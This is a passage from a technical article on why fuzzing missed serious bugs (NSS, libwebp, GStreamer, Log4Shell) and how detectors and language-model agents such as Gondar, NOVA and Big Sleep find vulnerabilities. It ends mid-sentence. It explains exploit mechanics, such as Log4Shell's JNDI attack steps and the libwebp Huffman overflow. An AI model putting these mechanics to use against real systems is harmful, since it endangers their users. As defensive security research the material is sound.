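If these results hold up, writing harnesses will limit fuzzing much less than it used to, and the work that follows will grow. Kilian and Ingram point out that more findings add to the burden on maintainers, who have to keep the harnesses working and write the fixes before users benefit.

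## Memory bugs that fuzzing missed in NSS and libwebp

OSS-Fuzz probably missed the 2024 OpenSSL bug because no human-written harness could trigger it. Two other serious bugs survived for years in code that fuzzers were already running. One was in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library, and the other in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images. Both let an attacker write past the end of a buffer, which AddressSanitizer detects easily. With logic bugs the problem is the oracle, but the fuzzers missed these two because they never generated an input that triggered the error.

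### An oversized signature in NSS

Programs use NSS to verify digital signatures, such as those on the certificates that identify web servers. Before verifying a signature, NSS copied it into a buffer of 2,048 bytes (16,384 bits), more than any realistic signature needs. For DSA and RSA-PSS signatures, it did not check that the signature fitted. It did compare an RSA-PSS signature's length with the length implied by the key, but an attacker can choose both. A signature longer than the buffer overwrote the memory after it.

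Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, discovered the bug (CVE-2021-43527) and wrote a postmortem on why nobody had found it earlier (Ormandy, 2021). NSS copied the signature into the buffer before verifying it, so a fake signature made of a few kilobytes of the letter A was enough to cause the overflow. A pointer a short distance past the buffer led to functions that NSS called immediately afterwards, so an attacker who overwrote it might be able to run their own code.

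Mozilla (2021) rated the bug critical. It did not affect Firefox, which checks certificates through a separate library, but Mozilla named Thunderbird and LibreOffice among the programs that use NSS to verify signatures. The notice on Openwall (2021), a security mailing list, included test certificates that crashed the old versions of NSS and failed verification in the fixed ones.

The original code dated from 2003 and became exploitable when developers reorganised it in June 2012. They made the same mistake when they added RSA-PSS in 2017. NSS was one of the first projects on OSS-Fuzz. Mozilla also ran its own fuzzers, with mutators written for the certificate format, and built NSS with AddressSanitizer every night. Google tested NSS separately until Chrome stopped using it in 2015. Coverity, a commercial tool that looks for errors in source code without running it, had monitored the library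 since at least 2008 and apparently missed the bug too.

According to Ormandy, Mozilla had good test coverage of the vulnerable code, relevant inputs in its corpus, and a mutator that could lengthen the right fields. He gave three reasons why fuzzing still missed the bug.

Mozilla fuzzed the components of NSS separately. A certificate first goes through a decoder, which turns its bytes into objects such as keys, and other code then uses these objects to verify the signature. The decoder's harness created the objects and immediately discarded them, so although it may well have produced a dangerously large key, it never used one to verify a signature.

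The fuzzers also arbitrarily limited each input to 10,000 bytes, a limit NSS did not have. Ormandy recommended raising it to 16,777,215 bytes, the size of the largest certificate a server can present when setting up a TLS connection. The 10,000-byte limit probably mattered less than the separate testing. An RSA-PSS certificate that overflows the buffer needs a key and a signature of slightly more than 2,048 bytes each. Together they take up less than half of the 10,000 bytes, so the limit made the fuzzers less likely to produce such a certificate but did not prevent it.

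The third reason was that OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of the project's harnesses into one figure. One harness imitated a TLS server and varied the messages it received, but always used the same built-in certificates. It ran the verification code many times without ever giving it an unusual signature. Other harnesses varied the certificate data but did not pass it to this code. In the combined figure, the vulnerable lines appeared well tested, although no single harness could trigger the bug. Ormandy recommended reporting coverage separately for each harness.

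Coverage percentages can mislead in another way. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2025) points out that OSS-Fuzz measures coverage as a share of the lines that at least one harness can reach, because the compiler usually removes the rest. Suppose a library has 10,000 lines, its harnesses can reach 4,000, and the fuzzer executes 3,000. The reported coverage is 75%, although the fuzzer has tested only 30% of the library.

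Ormandy found the bug while testing a fuzzer that records which code runs and the chain of function calls that led to it. He illustrated the idea with a small program that has a function for filling a buffer. One command calls the function with a length taken from the input, which can be too large. Another command calls it through a second function with a fixed, safe length. An input that uses the safe command covers every line covered by an input that uses the dangerous command, plus those of the second function. A fuzzer that removes redundant inputs from its corpus will therefore keep only the safe input, unless it also records the chain of calls.

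Ormandy doubted that finding the NSS bug required a better measure of coverage. He saw no reason why even rudimentary fuzzing could not have found it earlier. A harness that decoded a certificate and then verified it would have given an ordinary fuzzer a good chance of finding the bug.

### A malformed Huffman table in libwebp

The libwebp bug became known because attackers were already using it. In September 2023, Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, reported an attack on the iPhone of an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington. The exploit came from the spyware company NSO Group, arrived through iMessage, and worked without the owner tapping anything. Apple reported the bug to the WebP developers on 6 September and released its own fix a day later. Google released a fix for Chrome on 12 September. The two companies assigned different CVE numbers, but Beer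 (2025), who had obtained samples of the files the attackers sent, confirmed in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* that both numbers refer to the same bug.

Apple and Google published few technical details. Ben Hawkes, a former head of Project Zero, reconstructed the bug from the patch and described it in Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, published on 21 September. The reconstruction took him about three full working days, with a lot of help from another researcher, known as mistymntncop.

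The bug is in the part of libwebp that decodes losslessly compressed images. These images use Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. For example, a file might use 0 for the most common value and 10 and 11 for two rarer ones. The file stores only the code lengths (1, 2 and 2). The decoder works out the codes from these lengths and builds a lookup table.

Some lists of code lengths are invalid. A code that is L bits long takes up 1/2^L of all possible bit sequences, so the shares in a complete set of codes must add up to 1. The lengths 1, 2 and 2 give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The lengths 1, 2 and 3 give only 7/8, so some bit sequences match no code, and the decoder should reject the file.

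libwebp writes five such tables one after another into a single block of memory. Its developers had calculated the largest size each table could have if its code was valid. In the set-up that Hawkes used, the sizes were 654, 630, 630, 630 and 410 entries, for a total of 2,954. At four bytes per entry, this comes to 11,816 bytes, exactly the size of the block in his AddressSanitizer report. The block was large enough for any valid set of tables. However, libwebp checked whether a table was valid only after writing it, and an invalid table could be larger.

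Hawkes first spent a long time looking for an oversized table that libwebp would accept. He went through all the valid codes for the smallest table, and none needed more than 410 entries. He then realised that the fifth and last table did not have to be valid. Four valid tables of the maximum size fill the first 2,544 entries and leave room for exactly 410. If the fifth table is invalid in the right way, the decoder corrupts memory by writing past the end of the block before it checks the table and rejects the image.

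The invalid table differs only slightly from a valid one. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* lists how many codes of each length the five tables need. The codes' shares of the code space add up to exactly 1 in each of the first four tables, but to 32,726/32,768 in the fifth, which is about 0.13% too little. The fifth table takes up 414 entries, four too many. On these figures, if the first four tables were four entries smaller in total, the overflow would not happen and libwebp would reject the image harmlessly.

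The patch makes libwebp go through each table once without writing it. Hawkes initially thought this was meant to calculate how much memory to allocate, and wrote that the patch seemed to work "almost by accident". The patch prevents the overflow because the decoder now rejects an invalid table before writing anything.

### Twenty bytes without feedback

Better harnesses would not have helped much with this bug. OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed the lossless decoder extensively, according to its coverage reports. When SRLabs ran libwebp's seven existing harnesses on the finished malicious file, two crashed with the expected AddressSanitizer report. Those two could therefore have found the bug if the fuzzer had generated such a file.

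The lead developer of AFL++ then tried to find the bug starting from ordinary WebP images, but more than a dozen differently configured copies of the fuzzer produced no crash in three days. The fuzzer found the bug only when he supplied a file that already contained two thirds of the required tables, and that took about 40 hours. An earlier version of the article had reported that AFL++ could find the bug unaided, but the starting inputs had mistakenly included a partly corrupted file. Zalewski's warning about tests that set out to rediscover a known bug evidently applies here too.

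To save time, SRLabs also collected coverage only from selected functions in the experiment, and its list does not include the ones that build the Huffman tables, so the fuzzer may have had less guidance than usual. But OSS-Fuzz had no such restriction and had missed the bug for years. After the disclosure, Google released a fuzzer specifically for the Huffman code. Hawkes ran it for a while, and it did not find the bug either.

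SRLabs estimates that the fuzzer would have to get about 20 bytes right by chance, without any feedback. Twenty bytes can take 256²⁰ values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. At 10 trillion inputs a day, the rate OSS-Fuzz had reached in 2017, trying them all would take about 4 × 10³² years. Many different files trigger the bug, which makes the search easier, but even if a trillion trillion of these values worked, finding one would take around 400 million years on average.

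If a fuzzer got feedback after each correct byte, it would need about 102,400 tries to find the same 20 bytes, by the formula for the keyword example (256 × n²). That would take less than two minutes at a thousand runs a second. libwebp gives no such feedback because the decoder executes much the same code whether a table ends up with 600 entries or 630. An input that produces a larger table is closer to causing an overflow, but it reaches no new edge, so the fuzzer does not keep it. Comparison logging does not help either, because the bug was that the program never compared the total size of the tables with the size of the block.

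It is less clear which other methods could have found the bug. Hawkes suspects that the attackers found it by reading the code, and that a persistent reader would have wondered why nothing checked the size of the tables. He left open whether it could be found by symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknown and solves equations to find values that lead to a given place in the program. SRLabs believes that symbolic execution would fail too, and that probably only a formal proof of memory safety would have revealed the bug. This is an expert judgement, because SRLabs left symbolic execution out of its experiment.

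Hawkes compares the case with an earlier bug in the font library FreeType, which attackers had also exploited before the library's developers knew about it. FreeType had been heavily fuzzed too, but the harnesses did not use the library the way real programs did. He thinks up-to-date harnesses would have found that bug.

### GStreamer, Poppler and Exiv2

NSS and libwebp were unusually well tested. In *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* (December 2025), a GitHub Security Lab researcher examined more typical projects. In all three of his main examples, the fuzzer had never properly tested the buggy code.

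GStreamer is the multimedia framework of GNOME, a widely used Linux desktop. Ubuntu uses it to play videos and to generate thumbnails when someone opens a folder, so a malicious file can reach GStreamer even if nobody plays the file. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years when the researcher reported 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. The project had only two active fuzzers and code coverage of about 19%. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

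GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* lists all 29 bugs. Twelve were out-of-bounds reads, eight were out-of-bounds writes, and seven were null pointer dereferences. The other two were a use of freed memory and a use of an uninitialized variable. Almost all of the 29 are types of error that OSS-Fuzz routinely reports in other projects.

Besides low coverage, another problem was that MP4 files are hard to mutate. An MP4 file consists of nested boxes, each beginning with its own size. If a fuzzer inserts ten bytes into a box that is inside two others, it also has to increase three size fields by ten. AFL's standard mutations do not do this, so most insertions and deletions produce a file whose sizes no longer match its contents. Real videos are also large, which makes fuzzing them slow.

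The researcher therefore wrote a program that generated small MP4 files from scratch. It created a random tree of boxes, gave each box a type and some filler data, and calculated the sizes from the innermost boxes outwards. The filler let the fuzzer change the contents without changing the length. He generated about four million such files and did the same for the MKV video format. With these files, the fuzzer found some of the most interesting bugs, which it had missed until then.

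The release that followed the audit contained more than 40 security fixes, according to the announcement that Coopersmith (2025) forwarded to a security mailing list. Similar bugs have continued to appear. GStreamer's *Security Advisory 2026-0050 (CVE-2026-18295, CVE-2026-18296)* (2026) describes buffer overflows in a tool for recovering damaged MP4 files. The tool used the sizes stated in the input without checking them.

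Poppler, the library that displays PDF files on Ubuntu, had better figures, with 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage, but this fuzzing left out other libraries that PDF viewers depend on. Evince, for many years Ubuntu's default document viewer, also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an old format for scanned documents. The OSS-Fuzz build for Poppler did not include DjVuLibre, so the coverage figure did not account for its code. The researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague turned it into an exploit that took over the computer when the victim opened a malicious file.

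Exiv2 reads and writes the metadata in image files, such as the camera model and the time of the photo. OSS-Fuzz had found several vulnerabilities in it, but outside researchers were still reporting new ones after more than three years. GitHub attributes this to a common habit of fuzzing the functions that read files but neglecting those that write them. The writing functions can also process data from outside, as when a website converts uploaded images, but the danger is more obvious with reading.

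GitHub also warns that enrolment in OSS-Fuzz can make developers overconfident. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so the service does not fuzz them, and their developers may not notice. Working harnesses usually seem to keep most of their coverage. In data that Görz and colleagues collected from 342 C and C++ projects, average coverage fell only slightly over several years, but about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points within six months of their last update. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, accidentally cut their fuzzing coverage drastically and learned of it only through a security review in 2024.

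### One value among four billion

Full coverage would still not be enough. GitHub shows this with an example from a small web server, in which a function calculates

size = content length / (2 × 2,156 − padding)

The sender of a request chooses the padding, and a padding of exactly 4,312 makes the program divide by zero and crash. The fuzzer had executed this function 1,910 times without a crash, so a coverage report would mark it as tested.

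If the padding is a 32-bit number and the fuzzer picks it uniformly at random, each run has a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting the fatal value, and the chance of hitting it at least once in 1,910 runs is about one in 2.2 million. Real fuzzers favor some values over others, but 4,312 is not an obvious candidate. The function has no branch that depends on the padding, so 4,311 produces the same coverage as 7.

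One remedy, which the researcher calls value coverage, divides a variable's possible values into ranges and makes the program take a different branch for each. The fuzzer then keeps inputs from every range, including ones it would otherwise have discarded as redundant. This spreads its attempts more widely, and developers can use narrower ranges where they expect trouble, but it does not point the fuzzer to 4,312. Every extra branch also adds inputs to the corpus, so someone has to choose the few variables worth tracking. An existing libFuzzer option records the values used in divisions and would have worked in this example.

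Coverage does not capture the program's state (the values in its memory at a given moment), and whether a bug appears often depends on that state. A program with only twenty 32-bit variables has 2⁶⁴⁰ possible states, far more than any fuzzer could try. Fuzzing works as well as it does because most bugs either appear in a large share of these states or require the program to take a different branch to reach them.

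### What more computing power would change

More machines would find some of the bugs that fuzzers now miss, but probably with sharply diminishing returns. According to a rule that Böhme and colleagues proposed in 2020, finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, whereas finding a constant number of additional bugs in the same time takes exponentially more. *UltraFuzz* (2020) challenges the rule with experiments in which well-coordinated machines gained more speed than their number would suggest. That makes each machine more useful, but it does not help with a bug that the set-up rules out. How much computing helps depends on why the fuzzer missed the bug:

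1. Code never reached. GStreamer's untested modules, DjVuLibre and Exiv2's writing functions belong here, as does the FreeType bug. As with mbedtls, the remedy is a new harness, or adding the missing library to the build. More computing can help only if a harness does lead to the code and the fuzzer has just not got past an earlier check yet.

2. State or value never reached. Computing would cure the division by zero, since fifty machines at a thousand runs a second each could try every 32-bit value in about a day. It would not cure the libwebp bug, which required about 20 correct bytes at once. Nor would it have helped with NSS, where the harness that reached the vulnerable code always used the same certificates.

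3. Input too large. One bug in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, requires an input of more than two gigabytes, while AFL by default accepts at most about one megabyte. No number of machines will find it under that limit. Raising the limit makes every run slower, and extra computing can compensate for this if size alone triggers the bug. If a large file also needs particular contents, the search soon becomes impractical.

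4. Run too slow. Fuzzers typically stop a run after 1 to 10 milliseconds. A bug in Poppler appears only after a 32-bit counter has overflowed, which took 12 hours in a demonstration. Extra machines run more inputs side by side but do not make any single run faster. For a bug that takes ten seconds to appear, developers could raise the limit from 10 milliseconds to ten seconds, but if most runs used the full time, they would need a thousand times as many machines to test the same number of inputs.

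## Log4Shell and the bugs that do not crash a program

If a fuzzer had generated the right input for NSS or libwebp, AddressSanitizer would have stopped the run immediately. Other bugs cause no visible failure, so a fuzzer can trigger them many times without detecting them. The best-known example is Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a vulnerability in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log what they do.

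Log4j replaced certain expressions in a message before writing it to the log. For example, if a program logged the text `${java:version}`, Log4j wrote the version number of the Java installation instead. MITRE's *Log4shell and endemic vulnerabilities in open source libraries* (2022) reports that the developers added another kind of expression in July 2013 at a user's request. This expression looked up a name through JNDI, a standard part of Java that lets a program fetch data or instructions from another computer. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found that the developers accepted the feature through their normal process.

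Programs often log text that comes from strangers. A web server, for instance, may log the name of each visitor's browser, which the visitor can set to anything. This allowed the following attack:

1. The attacker sends a request in which the browser's name is an expression starting with `${jndi:`, followed by the address of the attacker's own server.
2. The web server passes this name to Log4j, which recognises the expression and hands the address to JNDI.
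3. JNDI contacts the attacker's server, which answers with a piece of Java code.
4. Java loads the code and runs it with all the permissions of the web server.

Newer versions of Java did not load remote code by default, but an attacker could still put a second expression inside the address, such as one that stands for a stored password. Log4j would replace that expression with the password and send it to the attacker's server as part of the request.

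Each component worked as its developers had designed it to. Every read and write stayed within bounds, so a memory check would have found no error, and the web server logged a line and kept running. The mistake was to let whoever wrote a message decide where the program fetched code from. The developers fixed this by switching the feature off from version 2.15.0, according to GCVE (2021), a vulnerability database.

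An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell on 24 November 2021, more than eight years after the developers had added the feature. Someone else disclosed the bug before the fixed version was generally available. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. The board also found that attackers had exploited the bug less than many experts had predicted, although nobody collects reliable figures on this.

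### A detector for remote lookups

In December 2021, Google (2021) announced that OSS-Fuzz would start fuzzing Log4j continuously, in partnership with the security company Code Intelligence. The company had developed Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java that OSS-Fuzz already ran on other projects. Google paid Code Intelligence $25,000 to make Jazzer detect remote JNDI lookups. Without such a detector, a harness for Log4j would have been of little use against Log4Shell, because Jazzer would have reported an unexpected error or a run that never finished, but not a connection to a remote server.

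The detector is a short check that Jazzer inserts in front of Java's lookup function. When the program looks up a name, the check tests whether the name is a remote address from the fuzzer's input. If so, it ends the run with a report, as AddressSanitizer does for an out-of-bounds write.

In the talk *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer*, Meumertzheim (2022), one of the company's engineers, showed a harness that passed the fuzzer's input to Log4j as an error message. After 284 seconds, Jazzer produced a string of mostly meaningless characters that contained a working JNDI expression, and the detector reported it.

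Meumertzheim warned that hindsight had helped. Besides adding the detector, he had needed to improve how Jazzer tracks a program's table lookups, and the method found the bug only when he fuzzed Log4j itself. Someone fuzzing one of the thousands of programs that include Log4j would probably have missed it. The result therefore warrants the same caution as Böck's Heartbleed experiment.

### Turning a forbidden effect into an event

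The same approach works for many other types of vulnerability. Meumertzheim reasoned that fuzzers are already good at exploring a program, so to find a new type of vulnerability they only need a way to detect it when it happens. To write such a detector, a developer first picks the operation through which the harm occurs, such as starting another program, opening a file or querying a database. Security researchers call a place in the code that performs such an operation a sink. The developer then chooses an effect that outside data should never cause there, and makes the fuzzer stop the run when it occurs.

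Jazzer's detector for command injection is a simple example. In command injection, an attacker gets a program to run operating-system commands of their choice. The detector reports an error if the program tries to run a command that starts with the marker "jazze". No real command has this name, so it almost certainly came from the fuzzer. The fuzzer therefore doesn't have to generate a harmful command. Jazzer also compares the attempted command with the marker and reports to the fuzzer how close it came, so the fuzzer can often build up the marker bit by bit, as in the four-byte keyword example.

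By April 2022, Jazzer had detectors for seven types of error, including command injection and the unsafe loading of stored objects. OSS-Fuzz gained SystemSan, which works for any programming language because it observes a program from outside. It does this through ptrace, a Linux facility for monitoring another process. Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) describes a serious vulnerability that SystemSan found in TinyGLTF, a C++ library for reading 3D scenes.

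A scene file can name the image files it uses. TinyGLTF passed these names to wordexp, a standard function that expands abbreviations in file paths. But wordexp also runs any text between backticks as a command and inserts the output. An attacker could hide a command in an image name, and it would run when anyone opened the scene. AddressSanitizer could not have caught this, even though the library is written in C++, because wordexp worked as documented.

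Each of these detectors contains a rule about what programs should do, for example that outside data must not choose which command runs. This rule is right for nearly all programs, so a developer can write it once and thousands of projects can use it. An exception is a build tool, because its purpose is to run the commands in a file.

Developers can also write a rule for a single program, even if it would be useless for almost any other. Meumertzheim's example is JsonSanitizer, a library that cleans up data so that a website can safely embed it in a page. Its output must never contain the tag that ends a script, because an attacker could add a new script after it. He wrote this as a one-line condition in the harness, and Jazzer found an input that violated it, in which a backslash disguised the tag until the library removed the backslash.

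### Comparing two implementations

Differential testing runs the same input through two or more programs that are meant to do the same thing, so nobody has to write a rule. If the results differ, at least one of the programs may have a bug. Researchers have used this method on C compilers, Java virtual machines and TLS libraries, which all have several versions written by different teams.

For example, one library might accept a certificate that another rejects as expired. Neither library crashes, and a tester who looked only at the first would see a normal successful connection. By comparing the two, the tester can find the problem without writing down the rules for certificates.

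Frankencerts (2014) generated test certificates by randomly combining parts of real ones. Later tools added feedback, much as AFL did for ordinary fuzzing. For example, NEZHA (2017) favours inputs that make the tested programs behave differently from one another in a new way. Such an input may be worth mutating even if it doesn't make any of the programs run new code.

A disagreement does not show which program is wrong, and sometimes neither is, because the standard does not specify the correct behavior. Somebody therefore has to examine the differences, and there may be many. For example, the output of a logging library that writes every message unchanged would differ from Log4j's on Log4Shell's expression, but also on harmless expressions, such as one that inserts the Java version.

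The method also misses any mistake that the programs share, which can easily happen if they follow the same flawed specification. And most software, such as a company's billing system, has no independent second version. Developers can instead compare the program with its previous release, but this detects only new bugs and also flags every intended change.

### Reaching a dangerous call and triggering it

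Even with a better oracle, a fuzzer may still fail to generate an input that triggers the bug. In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Jazzer on types of vulnerability it has detectors for. They belong to Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automated bug-finding and repair run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

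They assembled 54 vulnerabilities of 12 types from 22 Java projects. Nineteen were publicly known, 20 came from the contest, and the researchers inserted the other 15, modeled on real examples. They also supplied harnesses from which a fuzzer could trigger every vulnerability, so missing harnesses did not affect the results.

To exploit such a vulnerability, a fuzzer must generate an input that makes the program execute the dangerous call and also gives that call a value that sets off the detector. A file-opening function, for instance, may run thousands of times with harmless file names before it gets one that leads outside the permitted folder.

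Jazzer triggered 8 of the 54 vulnerabilities. When the researchers gave it about 33 times as much processor time, it reached three additional dangerous calls but triggered no more vulnerabilities. In half of the cases, it reached 95% of its maximum coverage within 15 minutes. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* attributes this to a "semantic gap" rather than a lack of resources.

They then tested Gondar, which combines Jazzer with language-model agents. Gondar first lists the potentially dangerous calls in a project and removes those that seem harmless. For each remaining call, one agent reads the code that leads to it and writes a short program that constructs a suitable input. If the input doesn't reach the call, a debugger shows how far it got, and the agent tries again. A second agent starts from inputs that do reach the call and tries to turn them into working exploits. Both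 agents pass their attempts to the fuzzer, which mutates them further.

| Set-up | Call not reached | Reached only | Triggered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 28 | 18 | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 25 | 21 | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer, steered towards the known calls | 27 | 15 | 12 | $98 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 12 | 5 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 5 | 41 | $3,051 |

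The best version of Gondar triggered about five times as many vulnerabilities as the large Jazzer run, at a slightly lower cost. Gondar reached 1.6 times as many dangerous calls (46 instead of 29), but most of the improvement came from the second stage, where it triggered 89% of the calls it reached, 3.2 times Jazzer's rate of 28%.

Fleischer and colleagues examined the 21 vulnerabilities that the large Jazzer run reached but didn't trigger. In 18 of them, the exploit had to meet complicated conditions, such as a valid archive with a malicious path inside it. Conditions can also keep a fuzzer from reaching the vulnerable code. In one of the contest's examples, a web application runs a command only if the hash of a request field matches the hash of a certain phrase. Random changes will practically never produce this phrase, and comparison logging does not work on hashed input. But an agent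 that reads the source code can copy the phrase, because it is written there.

Seven vulnerabilities required both the agents and the fuzzer. In ZooKeeper, a tool for coordinating servers, an agent produced an archive that was almost a working exploit, and Jazzer's mutations completed it. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro that worked without a fuzzer triggered only 16 vulnerabilities, even though the researchers had told it their locations. That agent also did not divide the task into two stages, as Gondar does, so the fuzzer's absence explains only part of the difference.

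In Gondar, the models propose candidates and Jazzer's detectors check which of them are real. With GPT-5, Gondar's filter kept 383 dangerous calls, of which 52 were among the known vulnerabilities. A person who received this list as bug reports would have had to reject about six out of seven, but the detectors did this automatically.

The researchers built both the system and the benchmark, and some of the public vulnerabilities may have been in the models' training data. However, the system has also found four zero-days in real projects, three of them during the contest. The more important limitation is that all 54 vulnerabilities were of types that a detector can confirm. The experiment shows that models can greatly improve the search when an oracle exists, but it does not test how well they do without one.

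### Bugs that need a statement of intent

Many types of vulnerability have no general detector, because the same behaviour can be correct in one program and a serious flaw in another. The table gives an example of each type.

| Type of bug | Example | What a detector would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization | A customer changes the number in a web address and sees someone else's invoice | Who may see each invoice |
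| Authentication error | A link for resetting a password still works a year later | How long a link should remain valid |
| Flawed protocol | A server accepts a proof of identity from someone who does not know the password | Which messages should count as proof |
| Information leak | An error message contains another user's email address | Which data is secret, and from whom |
| Broken business rule | An order for minus one laptops produces a refund | That quantities must be positive |

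In the first example, the server receives a valid request from a logged-in user, finds the invoice and returns it. The same steps would be correct in a public library catalogue when a reader looks up a book. The code may contain no hint that invoices are private, because the bug is a missing check. Somebody has to supply the fact that they are private or infer it from the program's purpose.

Zerologon, a 2020 vulnerability in the protocol that Windows computers use to log in to a company network, shows that a bug that does not crash a program can be easy to trigger. Because of an error in how the protocol used encryption, a proof of identity consisting only of zeros was valid for one in 256 session keys. Each attempt used a new key, so an attacker who kept sending zeros succeeded after 256 attempts on average. A fuzzer could make that many attempts quickly, but the server would report a successful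 login instead of crashing. Differential testing would not have been reliable either, because Samba, an independent implementation of the same protocol, was also affected.

Once someone has written down the rule, a machine can often check it. To test for missing authorization, a developer can create two users, give one of them an invoice, and make the harness report an error if the other can open it. To test for leaks, a developer can plant a made-up password in a program's data and search all output for it. These tests use the same technique as the "jazze" marker. They take more work per program than AddressSanitizer, whose rules apply to every C program, because the rules about who may see an invoice apply only to one company's billing system and may change with the next release.

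### Unit 42's NOVA

Language models might be able to infer such rules from a program's code, names and documentation. The largest claim of this kind so far comes from Unit 42, the research division of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that Unit 42's system NOVA analysed 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 vulnerabilities, only 85 of which matched vulnerabilities in public sources.

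NOVA uses several language models. Some agents read the code and propose vulnerabilities, and others write a proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates the flaw. The system replays the proof of concept in a clean environment, and then further agents try to refute the finding. People take part only in the final review.

Zou classified 4.0% of the findings as memory and calculation errors. Adding programs that hang or exhaust their resources brings the total for bug types that suit fuzzers to 1,121 findings, or 8.0%. The other 92% included missing authorization, path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder), code injection, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf.

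The 8% depends heavily on which projects Unit 42 chose.

| Language | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Java and related languages | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |

Only 1% of the projects were in C or C++, where most memory-safety bugs occur. A sample with more C code would have produced a higher share of findings that suit fuzzers. But the choice of languages only partly explains the result, because even if all 1,121 such findings had been in C and C++, they would make up only 58% of the findings in those languages.

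Zou's classification also underestimates what fuzzers can now confirm. Jazzer has detectors for path traversal, code injection and server-side request forgery, all of which Zou counts among the 92%. These types therefore have an oracle, which missing authorization lacks, but a fuzzer might still fail to generate the inputs that trigger them, as Team Atlanta's experiment suggests.

It is hard to judge how many of the findings are real. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Unit 42 has not named any affected projects, published any CVE numbers or said when it reported the flaws to the developers. NOVA's own pipeline confirmed the findings. A replay in a clean environment is strong evidence of a memory error, but for missing authorization it shows only that a request succeeded. Someone still has to judge whether the program should have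 refused the request, and in NOVA the models seem to make most of those judgments.

Zou treats the small overlap with public records as a sign that nearly all the vulnerabilities are new, but the overlap would also be small if many of the findings were minor or were not vulnerabilities at all. Most of the 85 matches became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, which suggests that at least these were genuine and that others were searching the same code.

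The total may also count some flaws more than once. Zou separately reports 1,280 flaws in packages that other software uses, and 4,141 cases in which an application's own code could reach a vulnerable package. It isn't clear whether the 14,090 findings include these 4,141 cases. If they do, the number of distinct flaws is below 10,000.

Zou compares the total with the OSS-Fuzz figure of over 10,000 vulnerabilities as of August 2023. But developers had already fixed those, whereas Unit 42 was still working with maintainers to disclose and patch its findings. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since the same article promotes its service for blocking attacks on vulnerabilities that have no patch yet.

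## Language-model agents on code that had been fuzzed for years

Memory-safety bugs in heavily fuzzed C and C++ code are a better test of language-model agents than NOVA's findings, which outsiders cannot easily check. AddressSanitizer can confirm memory-safety bugs, and years of fuzzing should have removed most of the easy ones from this code.

An agent of this kind is a language model that can read files, run commands and see their output. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the simple set-up that Anthropic used with its model Claude Mythos Preview. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access, and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". The agent then typically works in a loop:

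1. It reads the code and looks for a place where something could go wrong.
2. It forms a hypothesis, for example that a file with an oversized length field will overflow a certain buffer.
3. It writes an input that should trigger the bug, or a short script that generates one.
4. It runs the program on this input, usually with AddressSanitizer compiled in if the program is written in C or C++.
5. If nothing happens, it uses the output, extra debugging code or a debugger to find out why, and revises the input or the hypothesis.

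The first three steps replace mutation, and the fifth replaces a fuzzer's rule of keeping any input that reaches new code. After a failed run, a fuzzer has only a record of the edges the run took, whereas an agent can find out that an earlier check rejected the file because of a wrong checksum, and correct the checksum. The fourth step is the same as in fuzzing, so a wrong hypothesis wastes money but doesn't lead to a false report. Reading code takes much longer than flipping a few bits, so an agent tries far fewer inputs than a fuzzer.

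Anthropic first had the model rank the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that parses data from the internet would get a 5. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel, starting with the highest-ranked files, and told each to focus on a different file so that they would not all find the same bug. A final agent read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important, which AddressSanitizer cannot do.

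### Big Sleep and SQLite

Google Project Zero (2024) reported what it believed was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. The agent, Big Sleep, came from Project Zero and Google DeepMind and ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The bug was in SQLite, a database engine that OSS-Fuzz and SQLite's own developers had tested extensively.

The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related bugs that the developers might not have fixed. This approach, called variant analysis, is easier than an open-ended search because the agent starts from a specific part of the program and a specific kind of mistake.

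SQLite numbers the columns of a table from 0 and uses −1 to stand for the row number. One function, which plans queries on a built-in table of number sequences called `generate_series`, did not allow for the −1. It subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a small array. The following query asks for a certain row number, so the position came out as −2 and the function wrote to memory before the start of the array:

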